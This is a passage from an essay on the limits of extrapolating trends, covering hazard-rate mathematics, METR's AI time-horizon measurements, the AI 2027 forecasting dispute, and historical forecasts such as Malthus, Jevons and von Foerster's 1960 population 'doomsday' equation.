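| Years | Constant hazard | Hazard of 1/(99 + t) | Hazard that halves every decade |
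|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91% | 18% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 18% |

After ten years, the three are almost impossible to tell apart. In the limit, two make the event certain and the third leaves it unlikely, although it remains possible in every year.

If every yearly hazard is below one, the event is certain in the limit exactly when the hazards sum to infinity. An infinite sum is enough because 1 − h, the chance that the event does not happen in a year with hazard h, is never more than e⁻ʰ. The chance that the event has not happened is therefore at most e to the power of minus the sum of the hazards, which goes to zero if the sum grows without bound. If the sum is finite, the hazards shrink so fast that the product of the survival chances levels off above zero. In the halving case, the sum is 0.2, and e⁻⁰·² is about 0.82,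 which leaves the 18% in the table.

Raemon argues that a possible event probably happens if some process steers towards it and none steers away. This is therefore an argument about hazards. For AI, the hazard of someone building superintelligence could rise or fall. Partial successes raise it by making the next step easier. A treaty that grows stronger with age, or a shortage of new ideas, would lower it.

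Uncertainty about the hazard also makes a forecaster's estimate of it fall as time passes without the event, even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that an event has a constant hazard of 1% a year and that it is impossible. The probability that it ever happens is then 50%, not 100%. If a century passes without it, the forecaster should lower the probability that it is possible to about 27%, and the estimated hazard for the following year from 0.5% to about 0.27%.

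Rival outcomes are another complication. Nina Panickssery objected that "what can happen eventually will" proves contradictory things. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that someone builds an unsafe superintelligence and a 1% chance that someone builds a safe one, and that whichever comes first prevents the other. The formula implies that either outcome, considered alone, is certain to happen eventually. But only one can happen, and the unsafe one comes first with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. That probability depends on the ratio of the two annual chances, which can't be inferred from the fact that both outcomes are possible.

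### The time of perils

Philosophers have had a similar debate about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries. Ord hopes instead that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and can bring the risk down to a low level for good. Philosophers call this idea the time of perils.

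David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) shows that the value of removing extinction risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. If the risk is one in six in every century, humanity survives five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises that average only to six, because the same risk returns in the next. If the risk instead falls to 0.01% a century after this one, removing this century's risk raises the average from about 8,300 centuries to 10,000. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for so large a drop.

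Even a risk of 0.01% a century makes catastrophe certain eventually if it lasts forever, though it takes about a million years on average. The limit is the same for higher risks, so the value of reducing risk now depends on how low the risk goes and how soon.

### Inevitable by when

Borretti's *On Inevitability* (31 August 2026) objects to the word "inevitable" because of the same gap between the limit and the date. With no time limit, even human extinction is inevitable, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti compares building superintelligence now because it will come eventually to a person deciding they might as well die today because they will die someday.

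His replacement, n-inevitability, turns the belief into claims with dates, such as that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence is 10-inevitable. He rejects both claims, partly because so few companies can advance the technology. This raises the question of whether societies can refuse it.

Taken literally, n-inevitability is a very strict standard, because an event whose yearly hazard is always below 100% is not n-inevitable for any finite n, even if it is certain in the limit. A more usable version would set a threshold, such as 95%. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, an event reaches that threshold after 299 years. Reaching it within five years would take a constant hazard of about 45% a year, and reaching it within ten would take about 26%. We can then ask anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable within a decade what evidence supports a yearly chance that high.

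Putting a date on a forecast also shows what people can still change. Halving a constant annual hazard of 1% leaves the event certain in the limit but reduces the chance of it happening within a century from 63% to 39%.

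## How far a measured trend can be extended

Forecasters usually predict dates by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it, but curves with very different limits can look almost the same in the early data.

Suppose a quantity starts at about 1 and doubles every year at first. Its growth may be exponential. It may instead follow an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, say 1,000. Or its growth may be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, say 2% less.

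| Year | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | Exponential | Each doubling 2% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 37 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 396 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 2,113 |
| 15 | 970 | 32,768 | about 206,000 |
| 20 | 999 | about 1 million | about 41 million |
| Limit | 1,000 | No finite limit | Infinite in year 50 |

If the measurements are accurate only to within a factor of two, nobody could tell the exponential from either of the other two curves in the first eight years. By year 20, the highest of the three curves is about 40,000 times the lowest.

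An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential early on. If the exponential's value is E and the ceiling is L, the S-curve's value is E/(1 + E/L). When E is 1% of L, the S-curve is only about 1% below the exponential. When E equals L, the S-curve is at half its ceiling and half the exponential. A measurement error of a factor of two can therefore hide the ceiling until the quantity is halfway there. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to AI progress: small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

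### When the curve bends

A trend can slow visibly without being near a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of COVID-19 to Spain's official figures up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed. In their model, people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, so in the long run a share p/(p + q) of those who can still catch the disease is outside confinement. If that share is small enough, the epidemic shrinks; otherwise it keeps growing exponentially, but at a slower rate, until it runs short of people to infect.

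The curve bends in the same way at first whether infections will eventually fall or keep rising more slowly. With the median values from the fit, about 10% of susceptible people stay outside confinement, and infections go from doubling every 1.7 days before the lockdown to eventually doubling every 31 days. On a graph, this would look like an epidemic coming under control, but infections would still be rising. They would fall only if the share outside confinement were below about 5%.

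Data up to 29 March implied only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and the peak came around 18 April. Even then, forecasts of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

Castro and colleagues also checked whether poor data caused the uncertainty. They generated error-free data from their own model, using parameter values for which the lockdown fails, and fitted the model to the growth phase of that data. The fit still allowed a wide range of futures, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. Adding more data didn't always narrow the range.

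Similarly, a speed-up may be the start of superexponential growth or a shift from one exponential trend to a faster one.

### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how quickly forecasts go wrong when a trend does continue. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by a steady average amount each year plus a random surprise that carries over into later years. If K is the typical size of a surprise, the expected squared error of a forecast, in units of K², is

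(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term in the bracket comes from accumulated surprises and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which has a larger effect the further the trend is extended. The factor in front accounts for having to estimate K as well.

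| Years ahead | Typical error from 5 yearly changes | Typical error from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 K | 1.1 K |
| 5 | 4.5 K | 2.6 K |
| 20 | 14.1 K | 6.7 K |

The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast covers as long a period as the record. For longer forecasts, misjudging the trend matters more than new surprises.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula for forecast errors by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from various past dates, using only the data available at the time. The formula described the actual errors well once they allowed for surprises that are correlated from year to year. They could then estimate, for example, a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, after decades in which the price had fallen by about 10% a year.

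This is good evidence that technological trends can be extended, but Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that were improving. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Their formula also has no term for a ceiling, and faster trends had larger forecast errors. The fastest trend in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. AI time horizons have recently been growing about tenfold a year.

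### What METR has measured

METR finds a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and running the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. When the model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than people.

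METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the results. METR describes a two-hour task as work that a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job.

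In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
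| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision made recent progress look faster, though the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The choice of starting date affects the measured trend even more than the choice of tasks. The trend since 2024 is more than twice as fast as the trend since 2019.

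After this revision, a forum post called *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

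Growth did not necessarily speed up steadily between the 2025 report of a seven-month doubling time and the 2026 report of 3.6 months. The 2026 figure is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had already estimated for models since 2024. The estimates use different tasks and periods.

### How much the measurement could be off

Time horizons are hardest to measure at the top of the range, where forecasts start. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the November rate. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Even in the enlarged task set of January 2026, METR had measured human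 completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the trend. Plausible systematic errors moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every time horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow, though a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which AI reaches a given time horizon by about four months. The growth rate would change if the errors depended on task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one such possibility, that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

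Equal multiples of the time a task takes a human may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between about 2023 and early 2025, which may account for some of the apparent acceleration in those years but can't account for rapid growth since then.

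The trend may also fail to carry over to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that real work is on a slower trend and that adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. If the gap instead stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months.

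### From 27 hours to a work-year

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a 27-hour time horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2 doublings. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the whole increase would take 22 months. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, it would take 17 months. If each later one is 10% longer, it would take 29 months.

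The table shows the time horizon in hours under each assumption, to illustrate how the shape of the curve affects the result. The figures are not forecasts, and nobody has timed people on a representative set of year-long tasks.

| Months from now | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83 | 86 | 90 |
| 12 | 219 | 272 | 389 |
| 24 | 1,109 | 2,743 | about 37,000 |
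| 36 | 4,174 | 27,648 | Infinite |

After six months, the highest and lowest time horizons differ by only 8%, far less than the measurement error. After a year, they still differ by less than a factor of two. After three years, one is about two work-years and another is infinite.

The infinity comes from adding up the doubling times. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a share α, the first n doublings take

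T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α

As n grows, this approaches T/α, here 3.6/0.1, or 36 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into three years.

That date depends heavily on α. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 72 months. If each is 15% shorter, it does so after 24 months. The time to reach 2,000 hours changes much less, from about 20 months to about 15. A forecaster who doesn't know α can therefore usefully estimate how long the next six doublings will take, but can say almost nothing about when the curve reaches infinity.

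### The AI 2027 dispute

A curve of this kind was central to an argument about *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supporting document, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate, starting at 15 minutes. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to a superexponential curve in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before.

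In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this curve reaches infinity after T/α, or 45 months, whatever the starting point. Even if the time horizon started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years, the predicted date would still fall before the end of 2029.

The superexponential curve also makes the forecast date less sensitive to the time horizon a superhuman coder is assumed to need. Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. With 2,000-hour work-years, these thresholds differ by a factor of about 80. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the higher threshold takes 28 months longer to reach, but on the superexponential curve it takes only about eight months longer.

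titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a time horizon of a few months at that date. The three adjustable numbers in each curve were already too many for so few points to settle.

Besides the fit, Lifland and Jurkovic argued that later doublings might be easier, because a person who can do a one-month project needs few new skills to do a two-month one. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects. Fithian's analysis gives the argument little support so far, because the unusually easy stretch was among the shorter tasks, but the analysis can't be used to judge tasks that take months. Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the recent speed-up, but a single burst of progress in training AI to act as an agent could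 also explain it.

The model had a separate feedback effect, in which better AI speeds up AI research. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied a much larger speed-up since 2022 than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3–30%. This check is useful for any extrapolation, because a curve that is wrong about the known past deserves less trust about the future.

Lifland reviewed the critique before publication, accepting some points and disputing others. In the authors' reply, the fixes moved one of the model's medians from August 2027 to November 2029. This 27-month delay came from correcting the model, not from any news about AI.

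Later measurements haven't settled which curve was right. In March 2025, the leading model's 50% time horizon was about one hour. For November 2026, 20 months later, the seven-month trend predicted about 7 hours, a constant 4.5-month doubling time about 22 hours, and the superexponential curve about 48 hours. The measured horizon was 27 hours. If that measurement is accurate to within a factor of two, it counts against the seven-month trend but is compatible with both of the others. The comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks and the *AI 2027* model used an 80% success rate. But it shows that a forecast can be accurate for 20 months without showing what happens in the limit.

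### Must the time horizon become infinite?

One argument for the superexponential curve is a limit argument. A superhuman AI should be able to do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if people build such an AI, growth must become faster than exponential before then.

Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument without fully endorsing it. They noted that METR grades AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than people. They wrote that the time horizon won't be infinite if the chance of success keeps falling as tasks get longer. titotal objected that an infinite time horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that takes a human infinitely long.

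An AI has an infinite time horizon if its chance of success stays above 50% on finite tasks of every length, so it doesn't have to complete an infinite task. Its chance of success can keep falling as tasks get longer, as long as it levels off above 50%.

How far a trend in time horizons can be extended depends on how errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% hazard per hour of making an error that ruins the task. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is ln 2/0.01, or about 69 hours. Reducing the hazard to 0.1% raises the time horizon to about 693 hours, but it remains finite as long as the hazard is above zero.

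Now suppose the hazard starts at h per hour and falls by 63% every 100 hours, perhaps because the agent gets better at finding and fixing its mistakes as it learns about the project. The chance of success then approaches e^(−100h) as tasks get longer.

| Starting hazard per hour | Chance of success in the limit | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 118 hours |
| 0.8% | 45% | 201 hours |
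| 0.7% | 49.7% | 463 hours |
| 0.69% | 50.2% | Infinite |

A modest fall in the hazard raises the time horizon from 118 hours to infinity. The agent still fails almost half of its long tasks, so it is hardly superhuman. An infinite time horizon is therefore possible, but it is neither necessary for an AI to be very capable nor proof that it is. METR's method wouldn't show an infinite horizon, because the fitted curve always falls towards zero if success declines with task length.

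### What an infinite endpoint says about the present

Even if the time horizon will become infinite someday, that doesn't determine the shape of the curve now, because many paths lead to that endpoint. The time horizon could grow exponentially for 20 years and then shoot up when someone works out how to make agents repair their own mistakes. It could slow down before shooting up. It could already be accelerating by 10% per doubling, or by 1%.

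The infinite-horizon argument is about where the trend eventually ends up, so it doesn't establish which curve the trend will follow over the next few years. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that they didn't know how much evidence it gave for the period they were forecasting. Justifying a claim that growth is superexponential now requires evidence about the present, such as measurements showing that each recent doubling took less time than the one before or that AI is speeding up AI research. Even if every real time horizon must remain finite, growth could still be superexponential for years before it slows.

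### This can't go on

Extending a trend to its limit can also give reason to doubt that it will continue. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky considers a world economy that keeps growing at about 2% a year. After 8,200 years, output would be roughly 10⁷⁰ times today's (1.02⁸²⁰⁰). Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so the economy would need to get more than today's entire world output from each one. Nothing could travel far beyond the galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light.

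The argument needs a premise about value as well as one about physics, because economic output isn't an amount of matter. People can make a chip more valuable without adding atoms to it. But it is hard to see how one atom could support several economies the size of today's world economy. If it can't, steady 2% growth must end within 8,200 years, which makes its end 8,200-inevitable in the terms used above.

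This conclusion holds even if the estimated ceiling is wrong by a huge factor, because growth is exponential. If the true ceiling were a million times higher, 2% annual growth would reach it only about 700 years later. But the argument is a poor guide to when growth will stop. A ceiling at a thousand times today's output would stop it after about 350 years, and a war or a shortage of new ideas could stop it much sooner.

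The argument doesn't show that growth will slow down smoothly, either. Karnofsky considers stagnation, collapse and explosive growth as ways the present pattern could end. Explosive growth would bring the economy to its ceiling sooner. At 30% a year, for example, output would grow 10⁷⁰-fold in about 614 years.

AI time horizons reach the same kind of limit much earlier. If they kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would exceed the age of the universe in less than 13 years. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so the trend as METR measures it must end before then. It could end next year or continue for most of the next decade, and a forecaster would have to know what will stop it to say which.

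## Countervailing forces and how past limit arguments turned out

Long trends often end because of something that the trend itself sets off. To make this exact, suppose a quantity x would grow at a rate g if nothing opposed it, and that other causes subtract c from that rate:

growth rate of x = g − c

Those other causes are the countervailing forces. They slow the trend if c is between 0 and g, stop it if c equals g, and reverse it if c is greater than g. A war can raise c whatever the size of x. With a force like the drain in the water tank, c rises as x rises, so extrapolating the trend to its limit also means extrapolating the opposing force to its full strength.

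### Four kinds of force

*Saturation* occurs when a quantity has no room left to grow, as when a broadband company has connected every home. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post, argues that all exponential growth eventually meets a constraint, and that AI will meet one at about the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. A commenter agreed that progress will follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. The general argument is consistent with both views, because it shows that there is a ceiling but not how high it is. METR's measurements showed no levelling off as of November 2026.

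*Scarcity* occurs when a trend uses up something it needs. Scarcity depends on total past use, so the quantity can overshoot and crash instead of levelling off. For example, bacteria in a dish may keep doubling until the food is gone and then die.

*Substitution* occurs when people switch to something else, often long before anything runs out. It can end one trend while keeping a broader one going. Streaming ended the growth of DVD sales, for example, but people kept watching films.

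*Deliberate response* occurs when people act because they see the trend, as the Spanish government did when it tightened its lockdown in March 2020. Unlike the other forces, it can be strong while the quantity is still small, because people can respond to a forecast. Governments sometimes refuse a technology because of such a forecast.

### Why early data hide the force

How long a force stays hidden depends on how sharply it rises. Suppose c = g(x/L)ᵖ, so growth stops when x reaches a ceiling L, and we can notice a slowdown only once growth has fallen by 10%. With a larger p, the force stays weak for longer and then rises more steeply.

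| p | Share of the ceiling reached when we notice | Doublings left at the original pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 46% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.3 |

With p = 10, we would get about four months' warning for a quantity that doubles every year. Data from before that period would fit an unopposed exponential almost perfectly.

The phrase "all else equal" can hide the same problem. It is a safe assumption when the other causes are independent of the trend, but if one of them depends on the trend, we can't assume it will keep its present value while the trend grows a thousandfold. Raemon's argument about superintelligence uses this phrase, so it needs a separate reason to think that progress in AI won't strengthen the forces opposing it.

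### Malthus and food

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while its food supply grows by at most a fixed amount in the same time. If Britain started with 7 million people and enough food for them, a century of such growth would produce 112 million people and food for 35 million. Malthus expected hunger, disease and other checks to hold the population down to what the land could feed, so he did not expect it to reach 112 million.

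Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, and people were much better off by then. *The Bomb That Never Went Off* lists some of what Malthus missed, including substitutes for British land such as imported fertiliser and the railways and steamships that brought food from elsewhere. But the population also grew only about 3.5-fold, less than the fivefold increase in food that Malthus allowed for. He also wrongly assumed that people would always have enough children to use up whatever food there was.

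*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* traces Malthus's error partly to the period he extrapolated from. He was writing near the start of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall well before birth rates do. Population grows unusually fast in between, and he projected that growth forward indefinitely.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in India. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Dangers of Implosion*, Ehrlich was right that India's population could double in a generation, but new crop varieties helped world food production grow at least as fast. India's population grew as he predicted, without the mass starvation he expected.

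### Jevons and coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons projected British coal consumption forward at a growth rate of 3.5% a year. It would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961. Jevons concluded that consumption could not grow that much, because the total over the period would exceed the coal that Britain could mine. Like Karnofsky's argument, this takes a trend to its limit to show that it must stop.

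Output matched the curve at first. The curve gave 117.9 million tons for 1871, and British mines produced about 117.4 million. For 1911, the curve gave 467 million tons, but the mines produced 272 million. Output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and had fallen to about 190 million by 1961.

Jevons was therefore right that the growth would end. He expected the cost of ever deeper mines to end both the growth and Britain's industrial lead, and he doubted that anything could replace coal. Rising costs did play a part, but oil and gas later replaced coal for most uses. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 with plenty of coal still underground. By then coal was declining through deliberate response as well as substitution, because the government was phasing it out to limit climate change.

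### Keynes and leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. This has broadly held, as output per person in Britain and the United States is already in that range. He reasoned mostly from compound growth, which at 2% a year gives a 7.2-fold increase over a century.

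Keynes also suggested that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. American workers still average about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week, and German workers about 1,340, or 26 a week. Keynes expected that once people had enough, they would take further gains as leisure. An eightfold rise in output per hour would let people cut the working week from 48 hours to 15 and still have 2.5 times as many goods as before, but most have chosen to work longer and have more.

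So a forecaster can go wrong by overestimating a countervailing force or by overlooking a strong one.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model called World3 to track population, industry, food, pollution and resources together. Its standard run is an argument from scarcity, in which growth continues into the twenty-first century until resources become too costly to extract, and industry and population then decline.

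The book also illustrated how little a larger stock helps when its use grows exponentially. If a stock would last s years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts

ln(1 + rs)/r years

*The Limits to Growth* estimated that known copper reserves would last 36 years at the then-current rate of use, but only 21 years if use grew by 4.6% a year. With that growth, five times as much copper would last only 48 years.

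Yet known copper reserves are now roughly three times the book's figure, even though miners have since extracted more than that amount. The formula is correct, but s was not fixed, because reserves include only the ore that somebody has found and can mine at a profit. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and companies look for more and mine poorer ore.

In 1980, Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon also made a bet about whether resources would become scarcer, described in *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?* (Perry, 2026). Ehrlich bet that the prices of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would rise over the decade, Simon bet that they would fall, and Simon won. But Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 60% of them, so Simon's famous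 win is weaker evidence about scarcity than people often assume.

World3 has held up better in later checks than the copper figures. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, found that the data were closest to the standard run. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found a closer match with two other scenarios, one with twice the resources and one with rapid technological progress. The first ends in collapse and the second in a milder decline. The scenarios stay close together until about 2020, so earlier data can't show which is right, or whether any is.

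The disagreement about method continues. In *Human Population Collapse Ahead*, Bardi (2026) notes that demographers who extend past birth and death rates usually project a smooth levelling off or a slow decline, unlike models descended from World3. Bardi belongs to the Club of Rome, which commissioned the 1972 book.

### Infinite population in 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* projecting that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They argued that a larger population might grow faster because people, unlike bacteria in a dish, can communicate and work together against nature.

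In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N, so that

dN/dt = aN²

The solution is N = 1/(a(D − t)), where t is the year and D is the year in which N becomes infinite. The curve is a hyperbola, and each doubling takes half the time left until D. Von Foerster and his colleagues allowed a slightly more general exponent and fitted the curve to 24 population estimates covering nearly two thousand years. Their result was

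N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

The fitted date had an error of 5.5 years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
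| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The world's actual population is now about 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

The formula did well for a third of a century. It beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to bdnews24.com's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

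The critics were right that the population couldn't become infinite, but wrong about how soon the forecast would fail. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, according to a *Science* news story quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Other demographers objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That limit rules out an infinite population, but the formula doesn't reach it until 2025, when the population would be about 120 billion.

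The formula's failure showed up in the growth rate before it showed up in the population. The formula implied that growth would rise from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate peaked at more than 2% in the 1960s and then fell, dropping below the formula's rate in about 1975. The population was above the predicted level by then, so it took another two decades to fall below it.

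The trend broke because people had fewer children. Hart (2026) reports in *News just in* that the average woman had five children in 1960 and has 2.2 now, and that annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people. World population took 48 years to double from 2 to 4 billion, reaching 4 billion in 1974. On a hyperbola ending in 2026, the next doubling should have taken about 26 years, but it also took 48.

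Only part of the fall in birth rates was a deliberate response to the trend. Some governments, notably China's, restricted births because they feared overpopulation. But most couples who had two children instead of five did so because more of their children survived, contraception was easier to get, and women had more schooling and paid work, not to avert a catastrophe in 2026. Much of the change is closer to substitution, as parents put their time and money into fewer children or into other things. The same progress that let the population grow so fast also made large families less attractive, so the countervailing force grew along with the trend.

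Rocha (2026), who discussed the article with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never believed in the date. By Rocha's account, he wanted to show that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself, and that humanity should control its own numbers before nature did. The article did say that people would have to halve the birth rate, and they have since done so.

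The forecast was a riskier extrapolation than it looked. It extended a record of nearly two thousand years by only 68 years, but the population on its curve had doubled fewer than five times over that record and would need infinitely many more doublings to reach infinity. The date was also less certain than the error of 5.5 years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, finds that a curve with an exponent of 1.17, which reaches infinity in about 2100, also fits reasonably well.

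Some people now extend the opposite trend. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. Dean Spears and Michael Geruso point out in their book *After the Spike* that if this lasts forever, the population goes to zero. *If something can't go on forever, it will stop* (2025), a review of the book, argues that people would presumably take drastic action before there were too few of them to sustain civilisation, perhaps at 100 million. Assuming replacement takes 2.1 children per woman and a generation lasts 30 years, the population would take about 1,300 years to fall that far at 1.9 children per woman, and about 400 years at 1.5. Either would leave centuries to respond, though nobody has shown that a response would work.

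### Farm work and horses

Some trends do run almost to their limit. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and under 2% in 2000. Someone in 1900 could have argued that machines let each farmer feed more people, and people can eat only so much, so farming will need an ever smaller share of workers. Saturation drove this trend, because limited demand for food kept farm output from growing as fast as output per worker. In response, the US government has supported farmers' incomes since the 1930s, but this did not stop the decline.

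The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Horses became cheaper as demand for them fell, which worked against the change. But a horse has to eat whether or not it works, so the cost of using one could not fall below the cost of its keep. Once a tractor did the same work for less than that, even a free horse would have been more expensive to use.

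Neither trend reached zero. A few Americans still farm, and some of them, such as the Amish, use horses. The claim that held up is that the share becomes very small.

### What separates the two groups

Most of the arguments that failed assumed that people would keep meeting a need in the same way. Malthus expected Britons to live off British land, and Ehrlich expected Indian farmers' harvests to stay about the same. When the old way fell short, people had a reason to find another. The farm and horse arguments instead predicted that people would switch to a cheaper way, so substitution helped their predictions come true.

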